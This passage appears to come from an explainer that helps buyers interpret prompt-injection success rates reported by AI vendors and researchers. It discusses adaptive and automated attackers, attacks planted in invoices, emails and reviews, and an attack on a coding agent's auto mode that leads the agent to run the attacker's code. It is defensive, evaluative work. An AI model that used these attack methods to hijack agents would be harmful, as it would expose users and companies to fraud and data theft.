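The probes stopped almost four fifths of each attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they protected only two scenarios from the stronger attacker, which had 200 tries and needed one success. Like the 99% defence discussed earlier, the probes help most when a company blocks an attacker after a few failures.

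The share of attacks that the probes stop varies with the model they protect. They stopped about 80% of the stronger Shade's successes against Opus 5. Against Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted that attacker better than any other Claude model in the test, the same probes only reduced the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%. Had they stopped 80% there too, the rate would have been about 4%. One possible reason is that the attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 are often the ones that the probes miss. A buyer therefore can't calculate the risk of a model and a filter together by multiplying their failure rates, and needs a test of the combination to get that figure.

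When attacks rarely succeed, a safeguard's effect is hard to tell from chance. In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 failed twice with the probes on and twice with them off. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with the probes on in the older coding test, where Shade broke seven scenarios instead of four. The probes probably didn't cause the difference.

In the browser test, Anthropic compared no safeguards with its strongest set, called auto mode, which adds a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs the probes, but a customer can use it without auto mode. Anthropic gives no figure for that combination, so such a customer knows only that the rate is probably between 0% and 2.64%.

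Press reports often omit these details. When Anthropic reported a 0% rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in July, The Decoder's headline suggested that the model might have solved the problem. In the September test, which used different scenarios, 2.09% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with the safeguards turned off.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, contains two results for indirect injection. In OpenAI's own test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red plants instructions in outside content. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Astra was 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

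Differences between models look small when vendors report the percentage of attacks resisted. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October score for GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same family as Astra. Attacks succeeded almost 14 times as often against Sol (2.87%) as against Astra (0.21%), although their resistance scores of 97.13% and 99.79% look close. Buyers should subtract such scores from 100 before comparing them and check which model in a family each score belongs to.

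Astra's two results also differ by more than the number of attempts can explain. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.21%, the formula from earlier gives a 3.1% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. The average would be even lower if the success rate varied between scenarios. Gray Swan measured 8.5%, so its attacks or scenarios must have been harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's were.

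OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. Training against an attacker is a sensible way to make a model more robust, but a model will tend to do best against the attacker it trained against. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, successful attacks on Astra were 18 times rarer in OpenAI's test and about three times rarer in Gray Swan's. The different units account for some of that gap, and the training probably accounts for some of it too. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for the injection test.

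GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. In an account of how it built the system, OpenAI compares it with human attackers on a copy of the Gray Swan competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%, a more than sixfold difference when only the attacker changed.

OpenAI's scores measure attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach at a customer. TechRepublic makes this point about the previous generation's scores, but it applies to all of them. OpenAI's account of the Astra results also omits how many scenarios its own test contains and how many of them GPT-Red broke, so a buyer can't calculate a rate per scenario.

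### Which figures can a buyer compare?

The main results for indirect injection from the two September cards are below, along with the result Anthropic published for a Google model. "Safeguards" means safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model and test | Attacks | Safeguards | Success per attempt | Success per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Fable 5.1** | | | | |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | Off | 0.1% | 1.0% (*k* = 15) |
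| Coding, stronger Shade | Trained on the test's scenarios | Off / on | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 (*k* = 200) |
| Computer use, Shade | Trained on the test's scenarios | Off / on | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 (*k* = 200) |
| Browser, own test | Fixed | Off / on | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 (*k* = 10) |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra** | | | | |
| Own test, GPT-Red | Automated | Not stated | 0.21% | Not stated |
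| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | On | Only in a chart | 8.5% (*k* = 15) |
| **Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash** | | | | |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | Unknown | Only in a chart | 9.2% (*k* = 15) |

The safest comparisons are within one row, such as the coding agent with and without probes, or between models given the same test in the same card.

The Gray Swan results are the only ones that allow a rough comparison between vendors, but OpenAI reports 1,810 attacks and Anthropic reports 1,804. OpenAI also submitted a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 had its injection safeguards off but could hand requests to an older model. These differences are probably too small to explain a gap between 1.0% and 8.5%, but they could easily explain one between 8.5% and 9.2%. Neither company says in its account of the benchmark whether an attack must also stay hidden from the user, as most had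 to in the original competition.

Comparing OpenAI's 0.21% with Anthropic's 56.87% would be meaningless. Both are rates per attempt, but different companies built the attackers, one model had been trained against its attacker, and the scenarios are different. Anthropic's browser and coding results also cannot be compared or converted into each other, because they come from different kinds of attack and allowed different numbers of attempts.

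Meta's figures are harder to compare with other vendors'. The company entered SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, in the Gray Swan competition. SecAlign can't read images, so contestants attacked it in only 29 of the 37 scenarios, and its overall rate leaves out computer use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly twice its rate for tool use, and its overall rate would have been noticeably lower without them.

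Success rates can also be hard to compare over time. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum, which makes the tests uninformative. Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark for some older models because contestants had targeted them in recent competitions. Both decisions are reasonable, but a buyer who wants to know whether a product has improved over two years may find no test that covers the whole period.

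The model version matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, about eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A company that signed a contract based on the 8.5% figure may already be running a different model, and needs the figures for that model.

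## How much do success rates rise when the attacker adapts?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, using attacks tuned to each defence. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would all have gained from a defence that worked.

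Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks part of the text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after that material. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office software. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that revised its attacks after each failure succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

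Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it would take to break. They also tested each defence on the benchmarks its own developers had used, so the twelve defences can't be ranked by these figures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. Their strong automated search on AgentDojo succeeded every time against an undefended agent and 94% to 99% of the time against three common defences, including Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

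### Why static tests go out of date

A static test measures resistance to existing attacks, often written against earlier models. Developers can read those attacks and train a model to resist them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can also learn to recognise their wording without getting better at recognising malicious requests.

A bad result on a static test is still informative, because it shows that an attacker can succeed with old attacks. A good result shows much less, because the attacker can write an attack that isn't in the test. Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar distinction when it reported that standard defences for its Gemini models showed promise against "basic, non-adaptive attacks".

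Developers can also stop adaptive testing too soon. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences for image-recognition systems whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Something similar may have happened with DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions from text before the agent reads it. Its developers hand-wrote attacks aimed at the filter and reported a success rate below 1%. Ma and colleagues attacked it with an automated search and succeeded in 33.4% of cases. The two teams used different tasks, so the difference in attacks may not explain the whole gap.

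### Stronger models make stronger attackers

By late 2026 the leading models were much harder to hijack. Attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when testers replayed them against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) examined whether prompt injection was therefore a solved problem.

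The test used 100 artificial scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, while the attacker wants it to record a set of blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the attacker's action with almost exactly the right details.

The attackers' goals were deliberately harmless. A model that would otherwise follow an attacker's instruction may refuse it because the action is harmful. With a harmless goal, the test measures only whether the model follows instructions from someone it shouldn't. Google also switched off the safeguards that normally surround its models.

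The attackers were AI models too. Sixteen copies of one model worked on each scenario, sharing notes, with up to 320 tries between them. The table shows how many scenarios out of 100 they broke, so a lower number means a more robust model.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
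|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three Flash models in every scenario. Against another copy of Argon it resisted 87% of scenarios after 150 tries, and 66% after 320. (In a second comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash did break about 1% of scenarios, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run, broke about 3%. All three were still far behind Argon.)

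The defending model was the same in every column of Argon's row, so an attack success rate describes a particular defender against a particular attacker. If Google had run this test before it had Argon to attack with, it could truthfully have reported a rate of 0% after 150 tries. That figure would have become outdated as soon as attackers got a model as capable as Argon, even if the product hadn't changed. A buyer should ask which attacker the tester used, and when.

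Changing the attacker made a similar difference in Anthropic's coding test, where the stronger version of Shade succeeded about six times as often as the older one.

The 34% could also have risen with more tries, since Argon broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the next 170. Attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, Argon broke 65 scenarios in 150 tries, and 95 when it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Criminals who attack one company after another can learn in the same way.

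Newer models aren't always better attackers. Gemini 3.7 Flash did no better on average than 3.6 Flash. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models with more skill at other kinds of hacking are also stronger attackers, but the evidence comes mostly from Argon, which was far ahead on the hacking test they used. The link is weak among the less capable models. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on that test and Kimi K3 only 32%, yet they did about equally well when attacking Argon.

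The team ran only a small test with Google's usual safeguards on, in which GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. It had broken almost 90% of the artificial scenarios with safeguards off. But the test with safeguards used different scenarios and far fewer tries, so nobody can tell from these two figures how much the safeguards helped. The figures in the table are for models without safeguards, and a buyer shouldn't read them as rates for Google's products.

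### A filter that looked perfect

Ma and colleagues used a much more limited attacker. It had no information about which defence the agent had or what the user had asked for. It received only the success rate of its planted text and had six rounds to revise that text. The team used it to test ten defences on five models, and compared the results with those of AgentDojo's fixed attack.

PIGuard, a filter that screens outside text for injected instructions, blocked every fixed attack when protecting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

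The attacker's success rate depended heavily on how the user phrased the task. The attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything, as in a request to change an address to one given in the message, and in 54.2% when the user left the action itself to outside content, for instance by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The filter looks for text that reads like an instruction, but an attacker's request can pass as ordinary content if the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says.

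The finance director's request falls between these two cases because she tells the agent to pay, but the invoice supplies the amount and the account. Ma and colleagues have a category for such tasks, and the attacker succeeded in 6.3% of them when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with a different filter, ProtectAI. The rate was 3.9% for fully specified tasks and 20.8% for tasks that left the action open. The director would take on more risk if she told the agent to "deal with" whatever suppliers send.

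The choice of model mattered as much as the filter. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attacker raised the success rate only from 0.0% to 4.6%. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so almost any filter would have appeared to reduce the success rate to near zero. A buyer who sees a very low rate for a filter should ask for the rate without the filter.

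Filters can also block useful text. With PIGuard, the agent completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions instead of trying to recognise attacks held up better. The attacker succeeded in at most 11% of cases against each, even when the user left the choice of action open.

### Which kinds of attack did the testers try?

An adaptive attacker can try hundreds of variations of one idea and never find a different one that would have worked. Even a long adaptive test can therefore make a product look safer than it is if its coverage, the share of known attack types it tries, is low.

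*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single type of attack, the model resisted in only 36%. The restricted attacker presumably did better because the general one used too many of its attempts on types that worked less well.

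In the DeepMind study described above, the same model resisted 73% of scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked it and 34% when Argon did, also after 150 tries. A vendor could therefore have reported 73%, 60%, 36% or 34% for the same model and number of tries. The choice of attacker clearly has a large effect on the resistance rate, though the scenarios may have differed slightly between the two reports.

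AutoPI is an automated attacker that works through a catalogue of 34 attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis measure an attacker's coverage as the share of techniques that succeed at least once. They compared AutoPI with other automated attackers on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The most successful attacker broke 84.1% of the scenarios, but it used only 21 of the 34 techniques, and one technique appeared in over 99% of its successes. AutoPI's broadest version broke 42.9% of the scenarios using 31 techniques.

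So the attacker with the highest success rate doesn't necessarily find the most weaknesses. If a vendor trained its model to resist that one common technique, the 84.1% might fall sharply while other weaknesses remained, and a customer reading the new rate would have no way of knowing about them.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment on this kind of training. Researchers used two automated attackers to collect successful attacks on the same small model, then trained one copy of the model on each collection, one with 7,132 attacks and the other with 4,282. In the worst of three new attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11.

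Forty tasks is a small number, and the researchers chose ones where simple attacks already worked. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. They think this is at least partly because it contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks. A vendor's statement that it trained or tested an agent on thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many different kinds there were.

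Even full coverage has a limit, because a catalogue contains only the attack types that somebody has already described.

### Some methods fade on newer models

Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted two well-known jailbreaking methods to attack agents and tested both on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The better method succeeded in about 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, but in under 5% against OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025.

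The other method needs access to the inside of a model, so an attacker can use it directly only on open-weight models. Hofer and colleagues used it to build attacks on Qwen3-4B, then tried those attacks on other models. The attacks worked in fewer than 2% of attempts against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is good news for buyers, because if attacks built on an open-weight model rarely work on commercial ones, an attacker has to practise on the commercial product, which costs money and gives the vendor a chance to notice.

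But the low rate against GPT-5 partly reflects how the testers counted. The best attack succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, yet across four separate runs it broke 30% of the combinations at least once. The success rate also depended on which model wrote the attacks. It was 0.4% with the smaller GPT-5-mini and almost twelve times as high with GPT-5. A tester who used only the smaller model might have concluded that the method no longer worked.

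Damianakis and Psounis found that Claude Haiku 5.5 was even more resistant. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios. Their best attacker succeeded in only 6, even after hundreds of attempts at each scenario. The table compares this with the other results.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacker | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Up to 94 or more |
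| Qwen3.6-35B, no added defence | 10.4% | 84.1% | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with PIGuard | 0.0% | 4.6% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no added defence | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2 |

The rises come from different attackers with different numbers of tries, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a buyer can't estimate an adaptive rate by multiplying the static rate by a standard factor. The small rise for Haiku 5.5 may be due as much to the attackers as to the model. The attackers all used small or mid-sized open-weight models to write their attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis didn't test whether a stronger model would have done better. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, looked unbreakable until a much stronger model attacked it.

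### Are these attackers realistic?

Damianakis and Psounis say that their results don't estimate real-world risk. Their attacker knows the user's task, after each failure sees a record of what the agent did, and can retry hundreds of times. They regard this as generous to the attacker, and Anthropic takes the same view of its tests with Shade. Wang and colleagues call an attacker with full knowledge of the system and its defences an "unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario".

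The number of tries is the least realistic part of the DeepMind study, which let attackers return to the same moment in the same task 320 times. A fraudster who emails false invoices to a company can't do that. If the company notices the first few failures and blocks the sender, a success rate after 320 tries greatly overstates the danger from that fraudster. Some attackers in the study could also read the target model's step-by-step reasoning, which helped them. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8% of scenarios against Argon when it could read that reasoning, and none when it couldn't.

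Ma and colleagues argue that their attacker is realistic because anyone can plant text in a hotel review or an email and pay for access to a strong AI model. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the agent, because some successes are obvious from outside. For example, a thief who diverts payments can count the ones that arrive. This description fits an attack on many users at once, such as a planted review that thousands of AI travel agents will read. It fits an attack on a single company less well, because the thief may get only one success before someone investigates.

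Hofer and colleagues provide some evidence on how well attacks work when the attacker can practise in private on the same product. They developed general-purpose attacks on a sample of banking and office tasks, then tried them on other tasks. Against GPT-5, the attacks worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks in the same software as on the sample, but never worked in travel software, which the sample had excluded. Against the weaker Qwen3-4B, they worked almost as well even in the travel software. Practice therefore seems most useful when the victim's set-up resembles the attacker's. A company whose agent uses the same accounting package as thousands of others should expect less protection from attackers' unfamiliarity with its set-up than a company with unusual software.

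The harmless goals in the DeepMind study may make hijacking look easier than it is, because a model might refuse to delete a company's files even after an attacker had misled it. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can build a harmful act from steps that each look innocent. The objection is weak for an invoice agent anyway. Paying a fraudster looks almost exactly like paying a supplier, so the model's ability to detect harmful actions offers little protection.

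People also disagree about how much weight to give the effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Google's researchers take a more practical view. In a white paper quoted by SecurityWeek, they say they expect layers of defence to make attacks require more resources and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Either position can be right for a buyer, depending on what an attacker stands to gain. A day of computing is worthwhile for a thief who hopes to redirect a £500,000 payment, but not for someone who only wants to corrupt meeting notes.

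Real attackers may also have advantages that the tests leave out. AutoPI's attacker uses only text and can't choose where or when to plant it, but a criminal may be able to choose both. Damianakis and Psounis therefore warn that their figures don't set an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve. Many criminals will copy attacks they find online, and a recent static test is a reasonable guide to how often they will succeed. An adaptive test is a better guide to how attackers would do if they spent weeks on one target. An agent that can move large sums is far more likely to attract such attackers than one that only summarises meetings.

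## What does a test with no successful attacks prove?

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so that an automatic check replaces most requests for human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, a success rate of 0.00%.

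Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. This result and the earlier one can both be correct.

The commissioned test was serious. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand, and an attack counted only if it would have done irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and in 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on, so weak attacks alone don't explain the zero result.

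### The rule of three

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, 720 attempts would usually produce no successes. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true rate could be before zero successes would be unlikely.

As in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance that all *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true rate. By convention, a result becomes hard to believe when it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the limit is the value of *p* that solves:

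(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 720 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/720, or 0.42%. If the true rate were higher than that, Trajectory Labs would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

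The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower. Nor does it mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.42%, because that probability also depends on what the buyer had reason to believe before the test.

By the same rule, a vendor needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes to support a claim that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about three million to support a claim that it is below 1 in a million. No number of attempts is enough to support a claim that the rate is zero.

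### 720 attempts or 72?

The calculation assumed independent attempts, but Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. If a model resists a scenario once, it will probably resist the same scenario again, so the other nine runs add less information than nine new scenarios would. In the extreme case, all ten runs always agree, which leaves only 72 independent trials and an upper bound of 3/72, or about 4%.

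Runs of the same scenario probably agree more often than independent runs would, but not always. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per scenario, 720 attempts carry as much information as 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones.

Nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt failed, because the outcomes are identical whatever ρ is. Anthropic's later browser test of Fable 5.1, which also had ten attempts per scenario, gives a rough idea of its value. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded. If they had been independent, the successes would have fallen in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but they fell in only ten. Fitting a standard model of clustered data to those numbers gives a ρ of roughly 0.4.

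| Assumption about the ten runs | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 720 | 0.42% |
| Clustered as in the browser test | About 157 | About 1.9% |
| Always agree | 72 | About 4% |

The middle row is a rough guess, because the two tests used different scenarios. But a buyer should at least ask how many different scenarios a vendor tested, since repeating the same ones is an easy way to make *n* look large.

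### Five failures can be better evidence than none

The same reasoning works when a few attacks succeed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.16%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more successes if the true rate were at the lower end, and the same chance of five or fewer if it were at the upper end. For rare events, those limits correspond to about 1.6 and 11.7 expected successes, and dividing both by 7,124 gives the interval.

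The true rate on that set of attacks could therefore be less than a third of the published figure or more than double it. The real interval is even wider because the runs were clustered.

Even so, the upper end of 0.16% is well below the 0.42% for a test with no successes in 720 attempts. Judged only by the number of attempts, the test with five successful attacks is stronger evidence of a low rate than the test with none. A buyer who prefers the product with no reported successes may be rewarding the vendor that tested less.

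### How much of the zero was due to auto mode?

Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks with Claude's permission checks off, and they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, the drop from two successes to none with auto mode on could easily be chance.

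The models themselves had resisted almost every attack, so auto mode had very little to stop. The test is good evidence about the models' resistance to those attacks but weak evidence about how well auto mode works. Anthropic presented the comparison as illustrating the power of layered defences, which seems too generous.

Anthropic's article has better evidence on the check itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. In the study with paid testers described earlier, it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic rightly says the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, but real attackers look for weaknesses too. These results suggest an attack that gets past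 the model has a reasonable chance of getting past the check.

### Rehberger's attack was outside the test

Rehberger tested the 0.00% result with an attack aimed at this particular product. In his demonstration, the user makes a routine request and the attacker ends up running code on the user's computer. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the counts for three versions of the attack. Two worked in three of five runs, and the third in four of five.

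With only five runs, the 95% interval for three successes is 15% to 95%, which is too wide to support quoting "80%" as a measured rate. The count also leaves out any ideas that Rehberger tried and dropped before he had a finished attack. Even with these limits, the five runs show that the earlier result of zero successes doesn't hold for his attack. If each run had a 0.42% chance of success, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

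Rehberger's attack came from a different population, and both the 0.42% and the 4% apply only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios. In the same way, the margin of error from a poll of 720 voters in Leeds can't be applied to voters in Scotland. Even if Trajectory Labs had run each scenario 1,000 times without a success, and the rule of three had given a bound of about 0.004%, Rehberger's attack would have worked just as often.

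Even a large random sample of known attacks wouldn't solve this problem, because attackers don't choose at random. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were new to the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

One defence of the zero success rate is that Rehberger's attack wasn't prompt injection. Willison (2026) initially treated it as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", meaning that the attacker arranges the agent's surroundings so that a reasonable action does harm. He is right, so a claim that no prompt injection succeeded can be true even when the buyer loses the data.

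That defence doesn't cover two other prompt injection attacks. On 12 August, veganmosfet (2026) described an unrelated method in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*. Cornelißen reports that it led the agent to run untrusted code in six of ten trials. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* announced another attack that works against auto mode when Claude Code is checking the security of someone else's software. This attack worked on Sonnet 5, one of the three models with a score of zero. Three separate discoveries suggest that the weakness Rehberger found was not an isolated one, though they can't show how many more exist.

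He also found a problem that a success rate would not show. In a few runs, Claude detected the break-in and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the command, which shows that a check on drastic actions can also block those needed to stop an attacker.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it didn't treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* summarises Rehberger's account of the reply. In that account, Anthropic describes auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort check, and doesn't expect it to catch determined attacks built from steps that each look harmless. Anthropic says the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network connections.

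This is consistent with the launch article, in which Anthropic said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. It is harder to reconcile with how Anthropic's staff promoted the result. Boris Cherny wrote that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to approximately zero. A colleague suggested that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", according to Willison (2026). Willison had asked for independent confirmation at the time and described a kind of attack that he didn't think any version of auto mode could stop.

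Rehberger considers the advertised zero and the reply mixed messages. Crosley thinks the reply is honest and that the mistake was to market the number as a property of the product. For a buyer, the reply matters more than the number because it shows what the vendor is prepared to guarantee. A company that treated the 0.00% as a guarantee would have relied on one that Anthropic says it never offered.

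The figure also applies only to Claude Code 2.1.205, the version Trajectory Labs tested. At the start of September, Anthropic released version 2.1.257, which narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. Crosley points out that nothing in the release notes indicates whether the change would have stopped Rehberger. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, but the published tests cover only Claude Code.

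### Six thousand emails and no leak

A public challenge earlier in 2026 had a larger sample, and its attackers were real strangers. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and invited people to make it reveal the contents of a secret file, but nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. Willison, writing in June, put the total at about 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people.

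The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05% per email, which rises to 0.15% if each person counts as one trial. Either bound would be excellent if the emails had been independent, but they were far from it. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip messages that looked like more attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the target of a coordinated security exercise. A company's assistant in ordinary use won't be so quick to treat an email as an attack.

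The test also used only one scenario, with one assistant and one secret, so *n* is 1 for the share of scenarios that an attacker could break. The rule of three is an approximation for large *n*, so the exact formula is needed here. It gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out very little. VentureBeat reports that attackers working through a graphical interface broke the same model 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

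The challenge does support the narrower conclusion that a capable model with simple instructions can withstand many low-effort attacks from people who have read about prompt injection and want to try it. Many real attacks will be like that. Willison finds the result consistent with his impression that training has made leading models much harder to hijack. A buyer who wants an assistant to summarise email, and who has little to steal, can reasonably take some comfort from it.

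The result is much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker. Irarrázaval says that most attempts were single messages, and that someone who exchanged twenty emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent twenty variations at once. He wanted the assistant to answer every email, because each reply gives an attacker information, but he couldn't afford it. Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

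The assistant also had an easier task than the finance director's agent. Irarrázaval could tell the assistant never to reveal a password in response to an email, because no honest sender would need it to. The finance director can't give her agent an equivalent rule, because it has to pay people based on what they send.

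## How does a success rate become a risk of loss?

Suppose each attempt to hijack the finance director's invoice agent has a 0.1% chance of success. If attempts are independent, all *n* fail with a probability of 0.999^*n*, and otherwise at least one succeeds. So at any success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success follows the earlier formula for repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1.5% over 15 attempts and 63% over 1,000. The second figure is below 100% because one success per 1,000 attempts is an average. Some attackers who try 1,000 times succeed more than once, and 37% never succeed.

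| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
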